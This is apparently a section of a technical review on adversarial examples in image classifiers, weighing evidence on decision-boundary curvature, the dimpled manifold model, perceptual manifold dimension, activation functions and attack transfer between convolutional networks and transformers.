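Stevinson and colleagues take the match as evidence that attacks exploit interference in the last layer. But with ten class directions in a plane, moving the hidden vector toward one class necessarily changes the other scores in a nearly fixed pattern. The match therefore describes an attack's effect on the last layer but doesn't explain why tiny pixel changes can move the hidden vector so far.

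Reducing the overlap to a fifth raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by 31.5. As a share of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, robust accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a loss of capacity doesn't make the networks vulnerable, because robust accuracy stayed nearly flat while accuracy on blurred and noisy images followed clean accuracy. The same results also show that overlap between class directions isn't the main cause in these networks. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, and this experiment didn't control them.

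In Stevinson and colleagues' weight-decay experiment, which had no narrow layer, stronger decay reduced the effective dimension of the hidden vectors from 29 to 6 and raised the match from 0.14 to 0.79. A higher match doesn't by itself mean that a network is easier to fool. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether reducing feature overlap in a network of fixed size can make it more robust without hurting its performance. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) may provide a suitable method for language models. It describes fine-tuning that turns a model's activations into sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular features while preserving task performance, but leaves open whether this makes the model harder to attack.

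## Measurements of decision boundaries in trained networks

A ReLU network's decision boundary is exactly flat inside each linear region. But Croce and colleagues found that these regions are very small around real images, and Sotoudeh and Thakur counted many of them between an image and its adversarial example. How flat the boundary is over the length of an attack therefore depends on the combined effect of the bends where regions meet. Researchers have measured this flatness in trained networks, along with how many directions lead to a nearby boundary and how the boundary lies relative to natural images.

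### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Curvature describes how fast a surface bends away from a flat plane. If the boundary has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction, a step of length $t$ along the plane that touches it ends about $\kappa t^2/2$ away from the boundary. For two classes with score difference $F$, the curvature in a direction $v$ of length 1 along the boundary is

$$\kappa = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}$$

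where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero inside every linear region, so researchers either compare gradients a small distance apart or use a smooth activation function.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the nearest boundary point for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the curvature there in every direction. In both of the small convolutional networks they measured, the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few.

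The directions in which the decision boundary curved were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions at 100 training images into a set of 200 shared directions, about 6.5% of the total 3,072. Noise confined to these directions caused many more errors than noise of the same length in the remaining directions. A random vector has about 25% of its length in the shared directions, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations and only about 10% for the difference between two natural images.

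The shortest perturbation that takes an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary there, so it can't be one of the boundary's curved directions, which are tangent to it. The overlap between attack directions and curved directions must therefore arise across images, with directions that are curved near one image serving as attack directions for another. This fits the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. But the overlap doesn't show that curvature causes the vulnerability, because a network that is very sensitive to a few patterns could have both large gradients and large curvature along them.

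Decision boundaries seem to curve differently in trained networks than in random ones. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) reports that with random weights, the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with depth. For trained networks, *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls the evidence mixed, since some studies found flat boundaries and others found highly curved transition regions.

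Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They took 1,000 pairs of inputs that an ImageNet network assigned to the same class and looked for a path between them that never left the class. They always found one, even when one input was a photograph and the other was an adversarial example made from a photograph from a different class. They checked each path only at sample points, so they could have missed very short stretches outside the class. Still, the result suggests that adversarial examples belong to the same large region as ordinary images that the network assigns to that class.

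### Fifty directions to a nearby boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest l2 perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every image. Their accuracy figures for two ResNet-50 networks imply the following shares of images with a boundary within a given distance:

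| l2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The boundary is usually closer along the tenth direction in the standard network than along the first direction in the adversarially trained network. All ten distances in the standard network are well below 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel.

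A linear classifier couldn't produce this result. With ten classes, an image has nine score differences, each with its own gradient. A direction perpendicular to all nine gradients changes none of the differences, so an exact search would stop after nine directions. Since the search found 50, the gradients must change direction considerably within a short distance, unless the search was very inexact. The boundary can still be nearly flat in most of the other 3,000 or so directions.

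Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the ones they had found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they included more directions, which they took as evidence against isolated adversarial examples and sharp protrusions of the boundary. However, they excluded samples whose boundary point had pixel values outside the allowed range. This removed up to 60% of the samples in the standard network, probably the more distant ones, so the boundary may be farther away between the directions than their averages suggest.

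To measure curvature, they trained versions of the networks with the ELU, a smoother activation function than the ReLU. The boundary was much more curved along the adversarial directions than along random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did. Like the region counts of Sotoudeh and Thakur, the flatter boundary of the robust networks fits poorly with the linearity hypothesis. But adversarial training produced both the flatness and the robustness, so the comparison can't show whether flattening a boundary makes a network more robust.

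Paiton and colleagues also criticized earlier curvature formulas. Some published versions subtract $\nabla F \nabla F^\top$ from the identity matrix to keep only the part of $H$ that lies along the boundary, but this works only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the formula in this form. If they also computed curvature this way, their exact values would be unreliable, but the newer measurements also show that curvature is concentrated in the directions attackers use.

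### Similar attack paths, different robustness

Some researchers study the path of an attack instead of the boundary itself. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and recorded the loss and gradient at each of 20 PGD steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
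| adversarial, l-infinity size 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| adversarial, l-infinity size 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concluded that the shape of the loss curve doesn't reliably indicate robustness. But the curves come from attacks of size 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so similar curves are expected. The experiment shows that measurements within a given distance of an image can miss what happens slightly farther away.

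The gradient results are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine of 0.76 in the network trained at size 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at size 0.2. The second network's gradient turned more, and that network was more robust at the larger attack size. A stable gradient makes an attack easy to plan, but its success also depends on the size of the gradient relative to the output margin.

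### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a reason why training would put the boundary so close to images. Suppose all images lie on a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional space. The boundary starts above the sheet, and the network labels everything below it "cat." Training pushes the boundary down near the dogs, which the network misclassifies, and leaves it alone near the cats. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up, so every push moves it toward the sheet. The pushes weaken once the boundary has passed the misclassified images. After this clinging phase, shallow dimples are enough to put each image on the correct side.

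They observed both phases in a two-layer ReLU network trained on points along a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This pattern fits the model, but it would also fit any other process that makes a network sensitive early in training.

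The model also predicts that adversarial perturbations point away from the image manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel tested this by training autoencoders, networks that compress an image to $k$ numbers and rebuild it. They used the autoencoders to estimate the $k$ directions in which the manifold extends near each image, then restricted PGD to those directions. The restricted attack had to move the image several times as far as an ordinary attack did, while an attack restricted to the remaining directions had to move it only 1% to 3% farther than an ordinary one.

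However, this would happen even if the network had no preference for directions off the manifold. If a score is affine and its gradient points in a random direction, restricting the attack to $k$ of $n$ directions multiplies the distance by about $\sqrt{n/k}$:

| Dataset | $n$ | $k$ | Increase in distance for a random gradient | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
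| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive along the manifold than it would be with a random gradient. Direct measurements of how much of each perturbation lay along the manifold showed the same pattern. The autoencoders were also imprecise. For CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images were on average 7.9 away from the originals, while an ordinary attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.3. The tests therefore support the claim that most of a perturbation lies off the manifold, but mainly because most directions lie off it. They are much weaker evidence that training makes the network's scores unusually steep in those directions.

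Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel also used the model to reinterpret the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below each cat image and $\varepsilon$ above each dog image, with "cat" on the upper side. An attack moves the cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and the dogs up by $2\varepsilon$, and the experiment then swaps their labels. If the second network's boundary passes $\varepsilon$ above the shifted cats and $\varepsilon$ below the shifted dogs, it ends up where the first boundary was, so the second network classifies clean images correctly.

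But a flat boundary at the original height would separate the relabeled images just as well. The clean images would then all lie on the boundary, and the network would classify them no better than chance. The explanation therefore depends on the second network's boundary following the shifted images closely. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel illustrated this with a drawing but did not measure it. They also listed transfer between different networks as an open problem.

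### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attack can succeed without leaving the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* describes a dataset whose manifold is known exactly because a program generates the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. An ordinary PGD attack changes the pixels, while an on-manifold attack changes the program's settings and so always produces a valid letter. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, the paper approximates the manifold with a separate image generator for each class, so that an attack should not change the true class.

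For ordinary adversarial examples, the nearest point on the letter manifold was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. As with the autoencoder tests, this is largely what one would expect of any direction in 784 dimensions. On-manifold adversarial examples also existed on all four datasets but were much harder to find. They changed the image in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

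As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network was trained adversarially. The paper therefore treats on-manifold adversarial examples as generalization errors. Training on them improved test accuracy.

This separation limits how far test error can explain ordinary adversarial examples. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, every adversarial example was on the manifold, and robustness depended closely on the error rate. On the letter dataset, standard training could greatly reduce test error without making ordinary attacks harder. However, these attacks had an l-infinity size of 0.3, large enough to hide moderate gains in robustness if nearly every attack already succeeded.

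### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues measured the inputs that a network accepts as members of a class, most of which look nothing like natural images. They define the perceptual manifold of class $c$ as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise, repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises $\ln p(c \mid x)$, and clip them to the allowed range. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

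They estimate the dimension of a set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ along the principal directions of the samples:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

A variance-based estimate of dimension equals 10 if ten directions have the same variance and the rest have none. The two-nearest-neighbor method instead compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, $r_1$ and $r_2$. In a $d$-dimensional set, $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so the second neighbor is more than 10% farther away than the first about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions, but practically never in 500. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions.

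For the standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The neighbor method gave at least 500, compared with about 20 for the natural images. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it causes adversarial examples, arguing that if each class's perceptual manifold spreads through nearly all of image space, every image is close to every class.

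### Distance to a high-dimensional ellipsoid

They made the argument precise for a perceptual manifold shaped like a solid $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random center. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0, \sqrt{d/6} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big)^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each coordinate of the point and of the center has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6. The second term is the distance still to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions.

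In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoids because it treats them as spheres, although their radii range from 6 to 30.

The squared distance of 50 in the example is a distance of about 7, which is much larger than an adversarial perturbation. It is four times the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel and far more than the 0.1 to 0.25 that Paiton and colleagues measured for most images. The formula also shows that high dimension alone doesn't make the distance small. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would have an expected squared distance of about 467, not much less than the 512 between two random points. The participation ratio is the same for a ball of any radius, because multiplying all the variances by the same factor doesn't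 change it.

### The correlation across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. Robust accuracy fell as the dimension of the networks' perceptual manifolds rose. In the most robust networks, that dimension was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbor estimate. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

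The squared distance from a noise image to the point where the search stopped followed the same pattern, rising from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise images.

A few samples from the most robust networks looked like real objects. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples recognizable as a horse, a dog and a deer came from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, all the samples still looked like noise, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while the dimension of some classes hardly falls.

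CLIP gave similar results. CLIP compares an image with a text, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold for a text as all images whose cosine similarity to that text is at least 0.6. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom," the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. It was just as high for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg," so the high dimension doesn't depend on the concept described.

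The comparison with natural images is weaker for CLIP. Photographs usually reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple matching prompt, and white noise reaches 0.25. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore not in CLIP's perceptual manifold for "an image of a cat".

### Cause or restatement?

Strictly speaking, each of these perceptual manifolds has the full dimension of image space, including those of robust networks. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if its confidence exceeds 90% at one input, it also does so throughout a small ball around that input. The estimates therefore compare how the samples spread out, which depends on how they are found.

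The samples start as noise, which has nearly the maximum participation ratio. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet, almost exactly the figures for the standard networks. If a search needs only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence, its samples are still essentially noise. In a robust network, the search has to move much farther, and any patterns it repeats across samples will lower the ratio.

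Even a moderate change can lower the participation ratio a lot. Uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions has a total variance of 256. Adding a further variance of 25, spread over only ten directions, lowers the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 900, though the samples still vary in all the original directions. The dimension and the distance from noise therefore both partly measure how far the search has to go, so a correlation between them is unsurprising.

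Salvatore and colleagues used natural starting images to check distances, but their dimension estimates come from searches that started from noise. Starting from photographs would probably give a very different estimate. A standard network classifies almost any dog image as a cat after a tiny perturbation, so if the search started from dog images, whose participation ratio is about 10, the resulting members of the cat manifold would also have a ratio of about 10. Photographs would show how the network behaves near the data, where adversarial examples matter most, rather than across image space as noise does.

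The fixed 90% threshold also affects the comparison. When standard networks classify a test image correctly, they often assign at least 95% probability to the correct class, but robust networks assign only 60% to 70%. Reaching 90% therefore requires unusually high confidence only from a robust network. Part of the greater distance measured for robust networks could reflect their lower confidence rather than a more distant decision boundary.

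The measurements show that standard networks are vulnerable far beyond natural images. For every class, there are inputs close to random noise that the network confidently assigns to that class, which a theory limited to the image manifold wouldn't predict. But being close to every class is nearly the definition of vulnerability, and it doesn't explain why training produces vulnerable networks. The classes also can't each fill most of image space, because two classes can't both have more than 90% probability at the same input.

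To show that the high dimension of perceptual manifolds is a cause of low robustness, researchers would have to lower that dimension without training on adversarial examples and then test whether robustness rises. None of the 18 networks was trained with an objective that directly lowers it.

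## Comparisons between ReLU and other activations and architectures

Adversarial examples do not require piecewise linearity. After standard training, small perturbations also fooled Szegedy and colleagues' sigmoid networks, and Mouton and colleagues' swish networks kept at most 0.04% accuracy under attack. Direct comparisons can show whether ReLU makes the problem worse.

### Smooth activations under standard training

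The common smooth alternatives look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Softplus is $\ln(1 + e^z)$, SiLU (also called swish) is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, and GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$. Mish has a similar shape.

*dynActivation* (2026) compares several activations in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, apparently after standard training. A one-step attack of size 0.08 lowered accuracy by 62.8% with ReLU, 63.7% with Mish and 64.0% with swish. PGD at half that size (about 10/255) lowered it by 82.1% with ReLU and 82.4% with Mish. The paper's own trainable activation did 7.4 points better than ReLU against the one-step attack but only 1.7 points better against PGD.

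Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the shape of the activation function continuously. One of their families is $z$ times the sigmoid of $\alpha z$, which is the linear function $z/2$ at $\alpha = 0$, SiLU at $\alpha = 1$ and almost a ReLU when $\alpha$ is large. They used weak attacks because they didn't expect any network with standard training to resist a strong one. Robustness rose with $\alpha$ and then fell as the function approached the ReLU, and the most robust networks had $\alpha$ above 1. Softplus showed a similar but weaker trend. The ReLU's sharp corner may therefore reduce robustness somewhat, but a very gentle bend also reduces it.

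### Transformers, linear models and radial basis functions

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. Most vision transformers use GELU. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares one, DeiT-S, with a ReLU convolutional network of almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, using AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm:

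| Perturbation size | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| 0.001 | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transformer's small advantage appears only at perturbations of about a quarter of one brightness step. Some early papers reported much larger advantages, but *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that they often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites evidence that transformers are not inherently more robust than convolutional networks trained the same way. Transformers pretrained without labels are vulnerable too. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes an attack on one such model, DINOv2, that turns an image's features almost perpendicular to their original direction and ruins classification and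 segmentation.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear digit classifier, which has no hidden units, mislabeled 99.9% of adversarial digits with perturbations of size 0.25. Their radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only weakly to inputs far from every stored point, mislabeled 55.4% at the same size. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, the RBF network was less accurate than deep networks, and a one-step attack is a poor test of units whose gradients fade with distance.

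### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking.

In the earlier example, changing each pixel by 8/255 could shift a weighted sum of 3,072 pixels, with weights of +1 and −1, by 96. Suppose the sum is 30 for some image, and the network outputs the tanh of it. The same change per pixel can easily make the output negative. But the slope of tanh at 30 is about $4 \times 10^{-26}$, and a computer that calculates it as $1 - \tanh^2(30)$ gets exactly zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks perfectly robust. An attacker who differentiates the sum instead of its tanh succeeds in one step.

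Saturating activations such as sigmoid and tanh can therefore look robust without being so. ReLUs can also hide gradients, as in the toy models of superposition, where most units were off. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured a mild version of this in a ResNet-50 with standard training. A one-step attack of size 4/255 left 16.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 12.9% when the attack on the same network used the smoother slope of a softplus in place of the ReLU's, so ReLU's abrupt gradients had made the network look slightly more robust than it was.

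Researchers check for masking by adding more attack steps or using attacks that need no gradients. Dai and colleagues compared a four-step PGD attack with Square, which only queries the network's outputs. The two attacks ranked the activation shapes similarly, so masking probably doesn't explain the trends in the team's results. The shrinking advantage of the trainable activation in *dynActivation* is harder to interpret, because it could come from masking or from PGD leaving little accuracy to compare.

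### Why smooth activations can help adversarial training

Adversarial training computes an attack for every training example, so poor gradients can do more damage there. They can make the training attacks too weak, and they can also make the weight updates worse. Xie and colleagues separated these effects by replacing ReLU with a sharp version of softplus in only some of the calculations. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested them with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255:

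| Activation in the network | Slope used for the attack | Slope used for weight updates | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | ReLU | 33.0% |
| ReLU | softplus | ReLU | 34.5% |
| ReLU | ReLU | softplus | 35.8% |
| ReLU | softplus | softplus | 36.9% |
| softplus | softplus | softplus | 38.7% |
| SiLU | SiLU | SiLU | 42.3% |

The first four rows all describe ordinary ReLU networks, so their differences must come from how they were trained. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.3% and 69.7% where Xie and colleagues gave exact figures. Doubling the number of attack steps during training raised the ReLU baseline's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8. A function that is exactly zero for negative inputs, like the ReLU, but has a continuous slope reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so the benefit doesn't depend on nonzero outputs for negative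 inputs.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a related reason. The adversarial version of a training image moves as the weights change. In a smooth network, the difference between the weight gradients at two inputs vanishes as the inputs come together. In a ReLU network, the bound on this difference includes a constant that doesn't vanish, because a tiny change in the input can switch a unit on or off.

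The benefit has been less consistent on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues found that softplus and GELU helped but SiLU hurt, and that the SiLU network's training error was 4.1 points higher than the ReLU network's. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU worked best, but it found no general link between smoothness and robustness. Some of the disagreement may come from training settings. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that smooth activations are sensitive to weight decay and that SiLU outperforms ReLU under more advanced adversarial training.

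Later work suggests that how sharply the activation bends matters too. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU. Robustness peaked when it was between 4 and 10. Dai and colleagues had earlier let adversarial training adjust the bend itself. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

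| Activation | Dai and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic data | Yu and colleagues, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 59.27% | 51.37% |
| GELU | – | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 55.10% | 48.08% |
| SiLU with adjusted bend | 60.37% | 54.79% |
| softplus | 49.14% | – |
| softplus with adjusted bend | 60.94% | 54.57% |

The best activation in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, an adjusted SiLU, is almost a ReLU with its corner rounded off. Its second derivative at zero is 7, and it never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.02.

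Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to the loss being flatter as a function of the weights. But they measured flatness on networks with standard training and robustness on adversarially trained ones, and they trained each setting only once. Recent comparisons differ on whether smooth activations are better. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) found ReLU the best of eleven activations in adversarial training, but it used only the fast gradient sign method, which can overestimate robustness when gradients are masked.

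These results concern how well adversarial training works. The activations in the table differ by at most 12 points, whereas a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has 0.0% accuracy at the same attack size.

### Dense associative memories

Steeper activations change the network's behavior more than smooth ones do. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns and recovers the one that best matches an input. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) studied Hopfield networks in which each stored pattern contributes its overlap with the input raised to a power $n$, or nothing if the overlap is negative. They showed that such a memory corresponds to a network with one hidden layer whose activation is roughly $\max(0, z)^{n-1}$, which is the ReLU when $n = 2$.

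As in Min and Vidal's pReLU networks, many small overlaps add up to little when the power is large. Overlaps of 0.1 with 20 patterns of the wrong class produce a total response of 2 with $n = 2$, but only $2 \times 10^{-28}$ with $n = 30$, so an attacker has to make the input resemble one particular pattern.

*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) tested memories with 2,000 patterns, trained on MNIST without adversarial training. Test error was 1.51% with $n = 2$ and 1.80% with $n = 30$. Krotov and Hopfield then moved each test image along the gradient until it just crossed the decision boundary. With $n = 2$, the result looked like the original digit with speckled noise, while with $n = 30$ it looked like a blend of two digits. The memory with $n = 30$ correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$.

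This is some of the best evidence that standard training can produce a more robust network if the model changes. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the images had moved barely past another model's boundary. Szegedy and colleagues also found that their perturbations transferred poorly until they scaled them up. But adversarial images transferred between the memories with $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, so the small size of the perturbations doesn't fully explain the result. Gradient masking didn't stop the attacks, which reached the boundary for nearly every image, but it might have made their paths unnecessarily long. Krotov and Hopfield didn't measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, and they tested only fully connected models on MNIST.

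They also put the steeper activations into ordinary deep networks. These networks were more robust than ReLU networks but less robust than the dense memories, so the activation alone doesn't explain the effect. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that a network is robust just because it uses such activations.

Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, explains why these memories can be either robust or vulnerable. The analysis first appeared in *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024). A teacher network generates $M$ noisy examples of one hidden pattern, a list of $N$ values of +1 or −1. A student stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern. The student can do this in two ways, which correspond to different phases:

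- In the prototype phase, each example closely resembles the hidden pattern, so the student can settle on any one of them.
- In the feature phase, each example has almost no overlap with the pattern, and the student has to combine weak evidence from a huge number of them.

The attack replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pattern's entries with those of one stored example. In the feature phase, all the examples together pull the student back toward the pattern with a strength proportional to $\eta\alpha(1-\varepsilon)^{p-1}$, while the chosen example pulls with a strength proportional to $\varepsilon^{p-1}$. Here $p$ plays the role of $n$, $\alpha$ measures the number of examples, and $\eta$ depends on how noisy they are. Setting the two pulls equal gives the largest attack that the student resists:

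$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}{1 + (\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}$$

With $p = 4$, $N = 1{,}024$ and $\eta = 1$, about 22,000 examples give $\varepsilon^* = 1/3$, and 175,000 give 1/2. Random replacements have almost no effect in a large network, so the direction of the attack matters, as it does in image networks. In the prototype phase, the attack fails because the example it leads to is nearly the same as the pattern.

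The formula agreed well with simulations, but the attacks are not tiny, since about a quarter of the entries change sign at $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Thériault also points out that a teacher with one pattern can't fully describe misclassification, which requires at least two patterns.

### Transfer between architecture families

If adversarial perturbations depended on ReLU switches, those made for a ReLU network shouldn't fool a GELU transformer. Wang and colleagues tested this with perturbations of up to 16/255 made for a ResNet-50. The table shows how often they fooled two other convolutional networks and two transformers:

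| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten plain steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

MEF looks for adversarial examples where the loss stays high throughout the surrounding area. OPS averages over many altered images and random perturbations. With plain steps, the attack fooled Inception-v3, another ReLU network, only slightly more often than Swin, a transformer. Architecture affects how well attacks transfer, but a shared ReLU activation doesn't guarantee transfer. OPS fooled both transformers more than 90% of the time, which weakens the suggestion in *In Transformer We Trust?* that a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both families.

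Perturbations also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. The attack in *TESSER* (2025), which uses vision transformers to make its perturbations, fooled convolutional networks 74.4% of the time and other transformers 86.9% of the time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% among transformers and 72% to 82.4% among convolutional networks. Transfer was therefore highest among transformers, which don't normally use ReLUs.

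Some of the attacks that Wang and colleagues review deliberately ignore the ReLU's switching when computing gradients. One passes gradients through the ReLUs of a VGG network as if they were all on, and another uses the slope of SiLU instead. Both are meant to produce perturbations that transfer better, which makes sense if the pattern of active units is specific to each network but the weakness is shared. That weakness could still come from the data, gradient-based training or the near-linearity of all these networks.

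### Near-linearity without ReLU

The part of the ReLU account that survives these comparisons is that a network can respond almost linearly over the length of a perturbation. This doesn't require straight pieces. Suppose the inputs to a layer's hidden units are spread like a standard normal variable, and a perturbation shifts each of them by 0.1. The average change in a unit's slope is then:

| Activation | Average change in slope |
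|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.040 |
| GELU | 0.045 |
| SiLU | 0.035 |
| softplus | 0.021 |

About 4% of the ReLUs switch on or off, changing their slopes by 1, while nearly all the smooth units change their slopes slightly. The total effect of the smooth units' changes is similar to that of the ReLUs' or smaller, so Goodfellow and colleagues' first-order argument applies to smooth networks about as well as to ReLU networks. Montanari and Wu's theorem, which covers almost any activation at random weights, relies on the same kind of near-linearity.

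In a deep network, the changes in successive layers can add up. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large gradient changes in trained ReLU networks, which suggests that this happens, though such changes don't necessarily stop an attack. Near-linearity alone doesn't make a network fragile, as Tanay and Griffin showed with a robust linear classifier.
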